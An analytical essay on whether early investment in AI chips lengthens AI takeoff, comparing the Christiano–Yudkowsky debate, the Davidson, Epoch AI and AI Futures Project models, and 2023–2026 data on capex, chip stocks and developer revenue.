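| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Almost no rules cover how companies write it |
| Warehouses | Hundreds of billions | The limit on Amazon's robots is their software |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Many regulators welcome cars that are as safe as human drivers |
| Construction | Hundreds of billions | Builders can become more efficient at what the law already allows |

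He suggested that even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve many more people. He thought highly capable chatbots could more than double economic output by selling, coaching manual workers and doing the other jobs on his list. But he added that whatever weaknesses stop an AI from fully automating AI research will also hamper it in these other sectors, so much of the gain might come late.

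Yudkowsky found the list too optimistic because it didn't specify how much would go wrong. He said the same reasoning would have led someone in early 2020 to predict that some country would quickly build vaccine factories and sell doses before American regulators approved a vaccine. He also doubted that making work cheaper always leads to much more of it, since Amazon can't ship ten times as many goods just because its warehouse costs fall to a tenth.

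Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy. More importantly, he argued, past growth already reflects a normal amount of foolishness, so a forecast based on that growth does too. Even after the usual losses, AI would be far more important than earlier technologies. He also said that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had a lot of the market left to win.

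Shulman and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get more value from the chips than they paid for them. Yudkowsky said this was quite plausible on his view too, because companies could make money from AI at the edges of the economy without speeding up its core production. He named programming as a lightly regulated industry where, if he had to bet, he would bet on a big jump in income. His argument about regulation was therefore much stronger against a boom in world output than against a boom in AI investment, and only the investment boom matters for this premise.

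Later events support Shulman's view on investment. The largest AI developers now earn at least tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it from programming tools and general-purpose assistants. These products are software, the sector he had called almost wholly unregulated, and regulation didn't stop them from reaching customers or stop investors from paying for more chips.

Yudkowsky has done better so far on the wider economy. World output is still growing at about its usual rate, and factories, restaurants and building sites have changed much less than software has. Machine translation is another example. In 2021 he said he wouldn't be shocked if the next generation of language models translated well and many people used them, but that he would be much more impressed if this made it easier for people to work across borders. Models now translate well, but they haven't had any obvious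 effect of that kind. It's unclear how much of this is due to regulation, because ordinary delays in adopting new technology would look much the same.

Shulman's claim that chip buyers would profit is harder to judge, because developers' sales are still well below what the industry invests each year. Part of the spending therefore depends on expected earnings, as Christiano said it would. That spending still uses up a spending overhang, since a chip adds the same computing power whether or not its buyer profits. But the premise then depends on investors' confidence, which they can lose, as well as on the value of present AI.

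Regulation could also create the jump that early investment is supposed to prevent. Christiano thinks a fast takeoff is very likely if people won't or can't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day that changes. The unused ability would build up in the meantime, much as chips would during a ban on large training runs.

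## How economic models of takeoff treat investment

The early investment argument implies that a jump in spending before takeoff leaves less room for one during it, but does not quantify how much longer takeoff would last. Economic models do so by estimating how much effective compute AI needs to take over people's work and how quickly developers can get it. They treat investment very differently. Davidson sets a rule for how spending grows, Epoch AI assumes a planner who looks ahead to choose how much to spend, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, takes the growth of computing power as given.

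### Davidson's compute-centric framework

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) models how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and counts a task as automatable only if organizations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority. About half of world output pays for human labor, so automating 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

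In the model, AI automation and investment reinforce each other. The effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. As AI takes over more tasks, output grows and research on chips and algorithms speeds up, which raises the return on further investment in AI. The extra investment pays for a larger training run, which lets AI do more tasks.

Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) as how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do only 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

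The evidence for this number is weak. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training its predecessor, GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, for a total factor of about 100,000. A comparison with brains gives a smaller number. A 10% larger human brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120, and an AI model ten times larger might take 100 times the computation to train. It is also hard to automate only part of a job, because the tasks depend on each other, so an AI that can usefully do a fifth of the work may be close to doing all of it. But AI may suit some tasks far better than others, in which case it could do the easiest fifth long before the rest.

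Spending follows a rule. Once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, the world "wakes up" to its potential, and two things happen:

- Developers raise the share of the world's AI chips that they use for the largest training run by about threefold a year, until it reaches a cap. (The 72% growth rate Davidson gives beside this figure is closer to a doubling.)
- Total spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. Davidson bases this on past semiconductor sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime.

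In the simulations, spending on the largest training run stops rising as a share of the economy once it reaches about 1% of world output, or $1 trillion. Developers usually reach human-level AI before spending gets that high.

The share of chips used for the largest training run can rise quickly, and this room for growth is a spending overhang in the sense used earlier. In 2023 Davidson thought the share could rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but he expected that only a 10- to 100-fold rise would still be possible by 2030. Once the share can rise no further, the largest run's effective compute grows only about 2.5-fold a year, through higher total spending, cheaper computation and better algorithms. In a simple version of the model without automation, the rising share provides a 10-fold increase, and the remaining 1,000-fold increase takes about eight years.

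Once AI automates a share *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI labor, Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore raises output between twofold and eightfold, while automating a fifth raises it at most about twofold. The same formula applies to research, so AI speeds up research modestly at the start of the gap and greatly near the end.

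| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Automation by AI added | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | About 3 years |

A tenth of the simulations take less than 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5. Davidson's own median, after allowing for what the model leaves out, is also three years. His measure ends when AI can replace all human cognitive work, and he expects superintelligence less than a year after AI reaches human level.

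Some of the results directly support the early investment argument. Takeoffs of less than a year come mostly from simulations in which the gap is small and developers can still greatly increase the share of chips they use for training. When Davidson lowers his median estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI from 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹, the median takeoff shortens from 2.9 years to 1.7, partly because developers have more of the spending jump left to make when AI reaches the 20% mark.

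Davidson's model can't show that investors will act early, because he chose when they act. He describes his investment assumptions as "hacky", since nobody in the model weighs the cost of a training run against its likely profits. The 6% threshold also looks too late. Six percent of cognitive work is worth about $3 trillion a year, while the largest AI developers earn tens of billions. Their revenue may understate what AI could readily do, but the cost of training runs has already been growing about 3.5-fold a year, roughly the pace that Davidson assumes only after the threshold is reached. In his framework, this means that part of the jump in investment happens before takeoff begins.

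### Investors who look ahead

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, an imaginary planner running the world economy chooses how much to invest instead of following a rule. Each year, the planner divides output between consumption and investment in AI chips, chip research, algorithm research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner picks the path that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, counting later benefits for somewhat less.

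The link between computing and automation comes from Davidson. Additional effective compute automates nothing new until the total reaches a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates an equal share of the remaining tasks until AI can do everything. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, there are four such steps. The planner knows this in advance, so it will invest in chips long before they pay off if the eventual benefit is large enough.

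The planner has two reasons to delay buying hardware. Chips lose about 30% of their value to the economy each year through failures and obsolescence, so only about a third of a stock's value remains after three years. Better chip designs also improve only new purchases, whereas better algorithms improve every chip already installed.

Adjustment costs are a reason to start early. Chip factories take around two years to build and depend on specialized equipment, so expanding quickly costs much more than expanding gradually. GATE's formula for the cost of adding chips in a year can be written as:

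**Cost = V × [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χa)**

V is what the existing chips would cost at today's prices, and x is the number of chips added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. The constants a and χ determine how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. For illustration, the table uses V = $1 trillion, a = 1 and χ = 3.

| Chips added in one year | Cost at today's prices | Cost with adjustment |
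|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the existing stock | $0.1 trillion | $0.11 trillion |
| As many as already exist | $1 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Three times as many as already exist | $3 trillion | $21 trillion |

Quadrupling the world's stock of chips in one year costs $21 trillion. Reaching the same size by doubling the stock in each of two years costs about $7 trillion, ignoring depreciation and falling prices. A planner who expects to need the chips will therefore start buying early and spread out the purchases. The same costs shrink any remaining spending overhang, because quadrupling the stock in a year yields only a seventh as much computation for each extra dollar.

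GATE's optimal investment depends on the settings, so the model produces a different spending path for each scenario. The optimum can be far above actual spending, as a rough calculation shows. If replacing all human labor is worth $50 trillion a year, doing it one week sooner is worth about $1 trillion, roughly what Epoch AI finds the industry now spends on capital in a year. A planner certain that more chips would bring full automation forward by months would spend many times as much.

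Actual investors have good reason to spend less than this planner because they don't collect the whole benefit of their research. Epoch AI warns that the basic version of *GATE* could therefore substantially overestimate investment and the economy's path. An optional setting corrects for this by making the planner undervalue research, which lowers research spending and slows improvement in chips and algorithms. But GATE has no competing companies, so it can't show whether a race between them would push investment back up.

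Investors are also unsure whether AI will ever automate every task. Another optional setting represents this doubt by having the planner consider several possible relationships between computing and automation. These are identical at first, but in all except one, AI stops improving before it can do every task. The planner can rule out a relationship only as training runs pass the point where it levels off. Epoch AI finds that this uncertainty can reduce or delay investment.

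A simple example shows how the delay might affect takeoff. Suppose $1 trillion of chips will return $1.5 trillion if AI goes on to automate everything, but only $0.3 trillion if it levels off. At even odds the expected return is $0.9 trillion, so a sensible investor doesn't buy. If a new model then passes the level where progress might have stopped, the expected return rises to $1.5 trillion and everyone wants chips at once. Investors can thus leave a spending overhang without making a mistake, and a convincing demonstration could trigger the spending. Adjustment costs would then limit how many chips the new money could buy in the first year.

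In GATE, investment comes early because the planner can foresee what is coming. Yudkowsky objected that real investors often can't, so GATE explains the early investment argument more than it tests it.

### A fixed path for compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses less on the wider economy and more on research inside a leading AI company. In the first stage, AI automates all the company's coding. In the second, it matches the company's best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. In the third, it improves itself until it is far better than people at almost everything.

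The forecasters supply the model's computing power as a fixed projection, so success in the model doesn't attract more investment. ronbodkin (2026) also uses a fixed projection in *AI Takeoff*, which presents a variant of this model. Compute there grows about 2.8-fold a year, which seems reasonable to him for about two years unless markets crash. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, the forecasters' earlier scenario, projected faster growth of 3.4-fold a year for the leading company through 2027, with the world's supply growing 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it 1.5-fold.

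When the AI Futures Project lowered its projections for both compute and the number of human researchers, its forecast for when AI becomes a superhuman coder moved about a year later. The effect on takeoff after that point depends on whether AI research can keep accelerating without more chips. The group measures this by estimating how long each doubling of research speed would take compared with the previous one if only research taste improved.

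In the earlier AI 2027 model each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the newer model, each would take 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, these ratios lead to very different outcomes:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Growth in compute over that time, at 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | About 10 months | 2.3-fold |
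| 1.2 times as long | About 6.5 years | About 800-fold |

At a ratio of 0.7, takeoff is nearly over before new chips make much difference, so changing how fast compute grows barely affects it. At a ratio of 1.2, the supply of chips matters a great deal, and progress would in practice take much less than the table's 6.5 years because the growing supply would speed up research. In some of the group's simulations, the acceleration fades and AI reaches superintelligence only after compute has grown further. About 38% of the simulations had a ratio below 1.

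*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the case where software can't accelerate by itself. It tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If algorithmic progress depends on compute and both have been growing steadily, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

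Much larger cuts have a limited effect if AI research is already close to accelerating on its own. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a cap, starting in January 2027, of 15% on the share of a company's compute used for research that makes AI more capable. Such research uses 64% of compute in their example of a company today, so the cap would cut that compute by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

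The model's biggest recent error had little to do with investment. In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discussed an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

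Bodkin's variant shows how strongly such forecasts depend on assumptions other than compute. He assumes that AI improves slowly at judging whether a promising experimental result has real value, because that is hard to measure. Under this assumption, AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything arrives in February 2029. With the same compute projection, the date becomes June 2027 if this judgment improves as fast as other research skills.

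### When early investment slows or speeds takeoff

A small example shows how the timing of investment matters. Suppose today's AI needs 100 times more effective compute to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and another 10,000 times more to automate all of them. Better chips, better algorithms and ordinary spending growth raise effective compute 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every two and a half years. Investors can also pay for one extra hundredfold increase, either now or once AI can automate 20% of tasks. For simplicity, this increase is instant.

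| | AI reaches 20% | AI reaches 100% | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI doesn't speed up research** | | | |
| Late jump | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years |
| Early jump | Year 0 | Year 10 | 10 years |
| **AI doubles the pace after 20%** | | | |
| Late jump | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 years |
| Early jump | Year 0 | Year 5 | 5 years |

Without help from AI, early investment doubles the length of takeoff but doesn't change the date it ends. A jump in investment covers half the distance from 20% to 100% (on a logarithmic scale) if investors save it for takeoff, but none of that distance if they use it before takeoff begins.

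If AI speeds up research, early investment brings full automation forward by two and a half years because AI starts contributing sooner. Takeoff still lasts twice as long as it would if investment jumped late.

Early investment can also shorten takeoff if it speeds up research once takeoff has begun. A late jump might come from moving existing chips into one training run, while early investment pays for new chips and the factories to make more. More chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. If this raised the pace of research fivefold instead of twofold, takeoff would last two years with an early jump, compared with two and a half years with a late one.

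A takeoff after an early jump has to cover four tenfold steps, while one with a late jump has to cover only two, so early investment shortens takeoff only if it makes research more than twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the jump were only tenfold, a late one would leave three steps, and early investment would need to make research more than a third faster. The larger the jump that investors could have saved for takeoff, the more early investment has to speed up research to shorten takeoff.

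### What the equations settle

If the distance and the pace of research are fixed, using up a spending jump early makes takeoff longer as a matter of arithmetic. Extra computing power never delays human-level AI in these models, because it can only add to what developers have. The equations don't determine whether using up the jump lengthens takeoff more than faster research shortens it, because that depends on how much faster research becomes.

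The models also assume gradual progress. In Davidson's and Epoch AI's models, the share of automated tasks rises smoothly with effective compute, so they can't test Yudkowsky's claim that a small improvement might suddenly make AI far more capable. Davidson separately estimates about a 6% chance of a jump somewhere near human level that equals more than ten years of earlier progress.

The three-year estimate depends on assumed values, especially the size of the gap. If the requirements for human-level AI stay the same, a larger gap slows takeoff but brings human-level AI sooner, because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of effective compute.

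Davidson varied each input separately to see which ones affect takeoff speed most. The requirements for human-level AI had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The next five inputs all concern how well research effort turns into progress and how easily AI can take over the work. The growth rate of spending isn't among the top seven, though the first input matters so much partly because of how much room is left for spending to rise.

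## AI spending from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, the parent company of Google, together spent about $154 billion on capital expenditure, slightly less than in 2022. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. The speed of the increase also matters, because Christiano said a leap from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year would move him toward Yudkowsky's view.

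| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 155 | 154 | 250 | 413 | 720–740 |

The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from the companies' accounts, with Microsoft's quarters rearranged into calendar years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled the 2026 guidance at the end of October. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2023.

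The four companies have tended to spend more than they planned. Early in 2025, Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion that year and Meta $65 billion, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, and both spent more. In January, the four companies together expected to spend about $640 billion in 2026.

Growth has been steady since 2023. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the filings of these four companies and Oracle, another large cloud company, and found that their capex grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. In February 2026, it used the trend to project that they would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

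But the totals don't show that AI spending jumped in 2023. The four companies' capex was flat that year, while Nvidia's revenue from computing chips more than tripled, from $11.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next, according to Epoch AI. It reached $102.3 billion the year after. Part of the early money for AI therefore came from existing budgets. Amazon, for example, was building fewer warehouses after the pandemic.

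### How much of the spending is for AI

The four companies don't disclose what share of their capex goes to AI. If spending on everything else stayed at the 2022 total of $155 billion, AI would account for about 60% of their capex in 2025 and nearly 80% in 2026. This rough estimate could be too low, because some of the 2022 spending already went to AI, or too high, because ordinary cloud computing has grown since.

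What the companies buy is consistent with AI making up a large share of their spending. Epoch AI finds that servers and other computing equipment made up 57% of the growth in Microsoft's physical assets in the second half of 2025, and buildings 39%. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026, leaving $28 billion for the rest of the business.

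Published totals for the industry differ because they cover different companies and count leases differently.

| Companies counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $413 billion | $720–740 billion (guidance) |
| The same four and Oracle, with new finance leases | Nearly $500 billion | $770 billion (trend) |
| Those five and four Chinese companies | About $465 billion | $957 billion (forecast) |

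The middle row is from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* ("hyperscalers" are the companies that run the largest data centers). Epoch AI includes the value of new finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases) for every company, whereas Alphabet and Oracle leave them out of the capex they report. The last row is a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce's 2025 total, calculated from the growth rate, is lower than Epoch AI's even though it covers four more companies, so the totals depend heavily on definitions.

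None of these totals includes every buyer. The five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest belonged to smaller cloud companies, AI developers such as xAI, governments and others. Adding the developers' compute bills to the totals would count the same chips twice, because Microsoft's capex, for example, already includes chips that it rents to OpenAI.

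The whole industry's AI capex is nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 2022 the four largest spenders' capex for all purposes was about 0.6% of US output. These percentages only compare sizes, since many of the chips come from Taiwan and some of the data centers are abroad. Davidson's ceiling of 1% of world output applied to a single training run, which costs a tiny fraction of the industry's total.

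### From dollars to chips

Analysts measure the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares each chip with an H100 by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI developers widely use. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s. The total sold by the end of each year is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and the 2025 figure comes from its later work.

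| End of year | Chips sold to date, in H100-equivalents | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 6.9 million | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | About 20 million | 2.9-fold |

Epoch AI's estimates show the stock growing nearly 13-fold since the end of 2023. They also show about 70-fold growth over three years, but that figure is less reliable. It is too high because the data omit Nvidia chips from before 2022 and most other makers' chips from before 2024. Most of the individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

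Growth in the computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales for the whole of 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

Capacity has grown faster than spending mainly because chips keep improving. The four companies' capex rose 1.65-fold in 2025. If chip performance per dollar kept improving at its earlier rate of 1.49-fold a year, that spending would buy about 2.5 times as much new capacity as in 2024, close to the growth in the capacity chipmakers sold.

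Not all of these chips are running yet. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Peak arithmetic speed also measures useful work imperfectly, because chips spend much of their time moving data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

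Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Growth was uneven, with annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter alone.

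OpenAI is still private and publishes less about its finances than public companies do. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Epoch AI found in February that since each company first reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

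Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Its revenue would have to more than double from the level Friar gave to cover that.

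At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. Together with OpenAI's $20 billion, that is less than a tenth of the industry's annual capital spending, so the largest developers' sales alone are far from enough to pay for the buildout. Companies also make money from the chips in other ways, such as renting them to other businesses and using them to choose which advertisements people see.

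### Profits, debt and share sales

Most of the money has come from the large technology companies' older businesses, such as advertising, software and ordinary cloud computing. Jones pointed to this source in 2020, and it is now nearly used up. The four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus cash spent on property and equipment) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow.

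Epoch AI had projected roughly this timing. From 2023 to early 2026, cash from operations at the four companies and Oracle grew about 23% a year, while their cash capex grew about 70% a year. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, faster spending would require borrowing, selling shares or using up savings.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Alphabet spreads the cost of most servers over six years in its accounts, so buying $60 billion of servers uses $60 billion in cash immediately but lowers profits by only about $10 billion a year. All five companies remain profitable.

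Some companies have already borrowed heavily. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion the following month. Companies also make long-term commitments that don't yet appear in capex. Meta will provide 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, then rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Together these were more than five times its planned capex for the year.

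Smaller companies depend more on lenders. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that investors worry rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several data center developers and smaller cloud companies.

The largest developers have turned to the stock market. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks bought additional shares. Anthropic followed on November 19. It had planned to offer 825 million shares, which would have raised about $68.5 billion at the final price of $83, according to Milwaukee Sun, but it increased the offering to 980 million shares, or about $81 billion. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), called this the largest initial public offering on record, excluding SpaceX's additional shares.

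The $81 billion would pay for about two years of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but it is only 9% of the nearly $900 billion the company has committed to spend. Its suppliers Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest $26 billion, nearly a third of the offering. Some of this will return to them as payment for chips and computing, so the size of the offering overstates how much outside investors were willing to risk.

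### Cotra's forecast for a single training run

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Cotra projected that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. The cost would then double roughly every two years until it reached about 1% of the output of the largest economy. Jones estimated that the computation for GPT-3 had cost $5 million, so Cotra was predicting a 200-fold increase in five years.

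The 2025 figure was close. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the earlier example's price of 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the run would cost $1 billion, or somewhat less on newer chips. OpenAI's budget implies a similar cost if half of its compute spending went to research and development and a tenth of that half to final training runs, as in 2024.

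| Spending in 2025 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Capex of the five largest American cloud companies | $500 billion |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $16 billion |
| The half for research and development | $8 billion |
| Final training runs, at a tenth of that | $0.8 billion |

A training run costs far less than the industry's capex partly because it uses chips for only a few months. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. If it lasted five years, using the whole site for three months would account for $1.75 billion of that cost, before electricity. The site could be used the rest of the time for experiments, serving customers and later models.

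Cotra's forecast looks too low for 2026. It implies that the largest training run would cost about $1.4 billion, but OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion on final training runs if it divided its $50 billion compute budget in the same proportions as before. This comparison is uncertain because OpenAI may now divide its budget differently and may spread the money over several models.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast for the industry

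Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He forecast that total AI investment would be about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in 2024 | $150 billion | Over $100 billion for Nvidia's chips alone |
| Investment in 2026 | $500 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
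| H100-equivalents sold in 2024 | 5–10 million | 5.3 million |
| H100-equivalents sold in 2026 | Tens of millions | Over 30 million if sales grow 2.5-fold |

His 2024 figure was about right, since total spending includes buildings, power equipment and other makers' chips in addition to Nvidia's sales. His 2026 figure was too low, possibly by half. The four largest companies' spending alone is more than $565 billion above its 2022 level. He was more accurate about chips than about money. This suggests that each unit of computing capacity has cost more than he expected, although some of the 2026 spending is for buildings that don't have chips yet.

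Aschenbrenner also expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents, use a gigawatt of power and cost tens of billions of dollars. New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, comes close. Such sites have grown more steadily than his forecast might suggest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had risen by a factor of 1.9 each year since 2019.

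His forecast was tested over a shorter period than Cotra's, because by mid-2024 he could already see the first year of the boom. He also predicted that investment would double every year after 2026, whereas capex at the largest companies has grown about 70% a year. Spending started from a higher level than he expected, so it could still reach the $2 trillion he forecast for 2028 by growing about 41% a year.

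## Whether the spending is evidence for slow takeoff

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how much money would go into AI before the decisive systems arrived. Christiano estimated that the world was then spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research. He was betting on "something more like trillions" before those systems arrived. Along the way, he expected Google alone to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip factories to expand enormously. He expected most of the money to be invested in the hope of future profit, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too.

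Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but he could imagine AI escaping regulation, earning a trillion dollars and setting off a trillion-dollar competition. He later conceded that there might be "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D", but said the system that ends the world could still be an odd prototype separate from that work.

The table compares Christiano's expectations with the situation in late 2026. The revenue figure is an outside estimate that You and Bye (2026) quote in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

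| Christiano's expectation in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trillions of dollars a year for AI and hardware research | AI capex approaching $1 trillion a year, only part of it for research |
| Hundreds of billions at Google for automating AI research | About $200 billion of capex at Alphabet for all purposes |
| Revenue probably in the trillions | Generative AI revenue approaching $200 billion a year |
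| Computing hardware and software at 10–20% of the economy | AI capex at almost 1% of world output |

Christiano was describing the last stage before AI takes over its own improvement and gave no dates, so spending below these figures isn't yet evidence against him. Spending has moved much closer to what he described. But it hasn't reached the level Yudkowsky thought nearly impossible, and Yudkowsky's later remark is consistent with what has happened so far. The 2021 record therefore favors Christiano only modestly. Christiano complained at the time that Yudkowsky's view seemed to predict nothing unusual until the very end, which makes it hard for any earlier event to contradict it.

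### Christiano's calculation

In an online discussion in 2023, Christiano tried to work out how much this kind of evidence should count. He asked how much AI would earn each year before it could double world output annually. Slow takeoff implies tens of trillions of dollars, while fast takeoff implies a smaller figure, which he took to be anywhere from $10 million, the scale of ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

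He then spread the fast view's probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. The range contains six tenfold steps, and takeoff is equally likely to begin in any of them. When AI revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have gone by. The fast view gave only a four-in-six chance of getting that far, whereas the slow view treats it as practically certain. The evidence therefore favors slow takeoff by a factor of 6/4, or 3/2. At $100 billion, four steps have gone by and the factor is 6/2, or 3. In general:

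**Factor = log(U / L) / log(U / R)**

L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range, and R is the level AI has reached. Someone who began with even odds would give slow takeoff a 60% chance at $1 billion and 75% at $100 billion. The factor of 3 covers the whole increase from $10 million, so it includes the factor of 3/2 at $1 billion.

Until a takeoff happens, this evidence can only favor the slow view, which Christiano thought was unavoidable. If one person expects the world to end on a certain date and another thinks it could end at any moment before then, the second person's view becomes less likely every day that the world survives. The evidence can also strongly favor slow takeoff just before a fast one begins. If a fast takeoff began when AI was earning $5 trillion a year, the calculation would have favored slow takeoff by about 20 to 1 the day before, because on the fast view's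 assumptions there is only a 5% chance of AI earning that much before takeoff.

Christiano guessed that large general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later, if not sooner. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of about $30 billion, according to You and Bye.

### The same calculation in late 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Together they earn about $131 billion a year, which gives a factor of 3.2.

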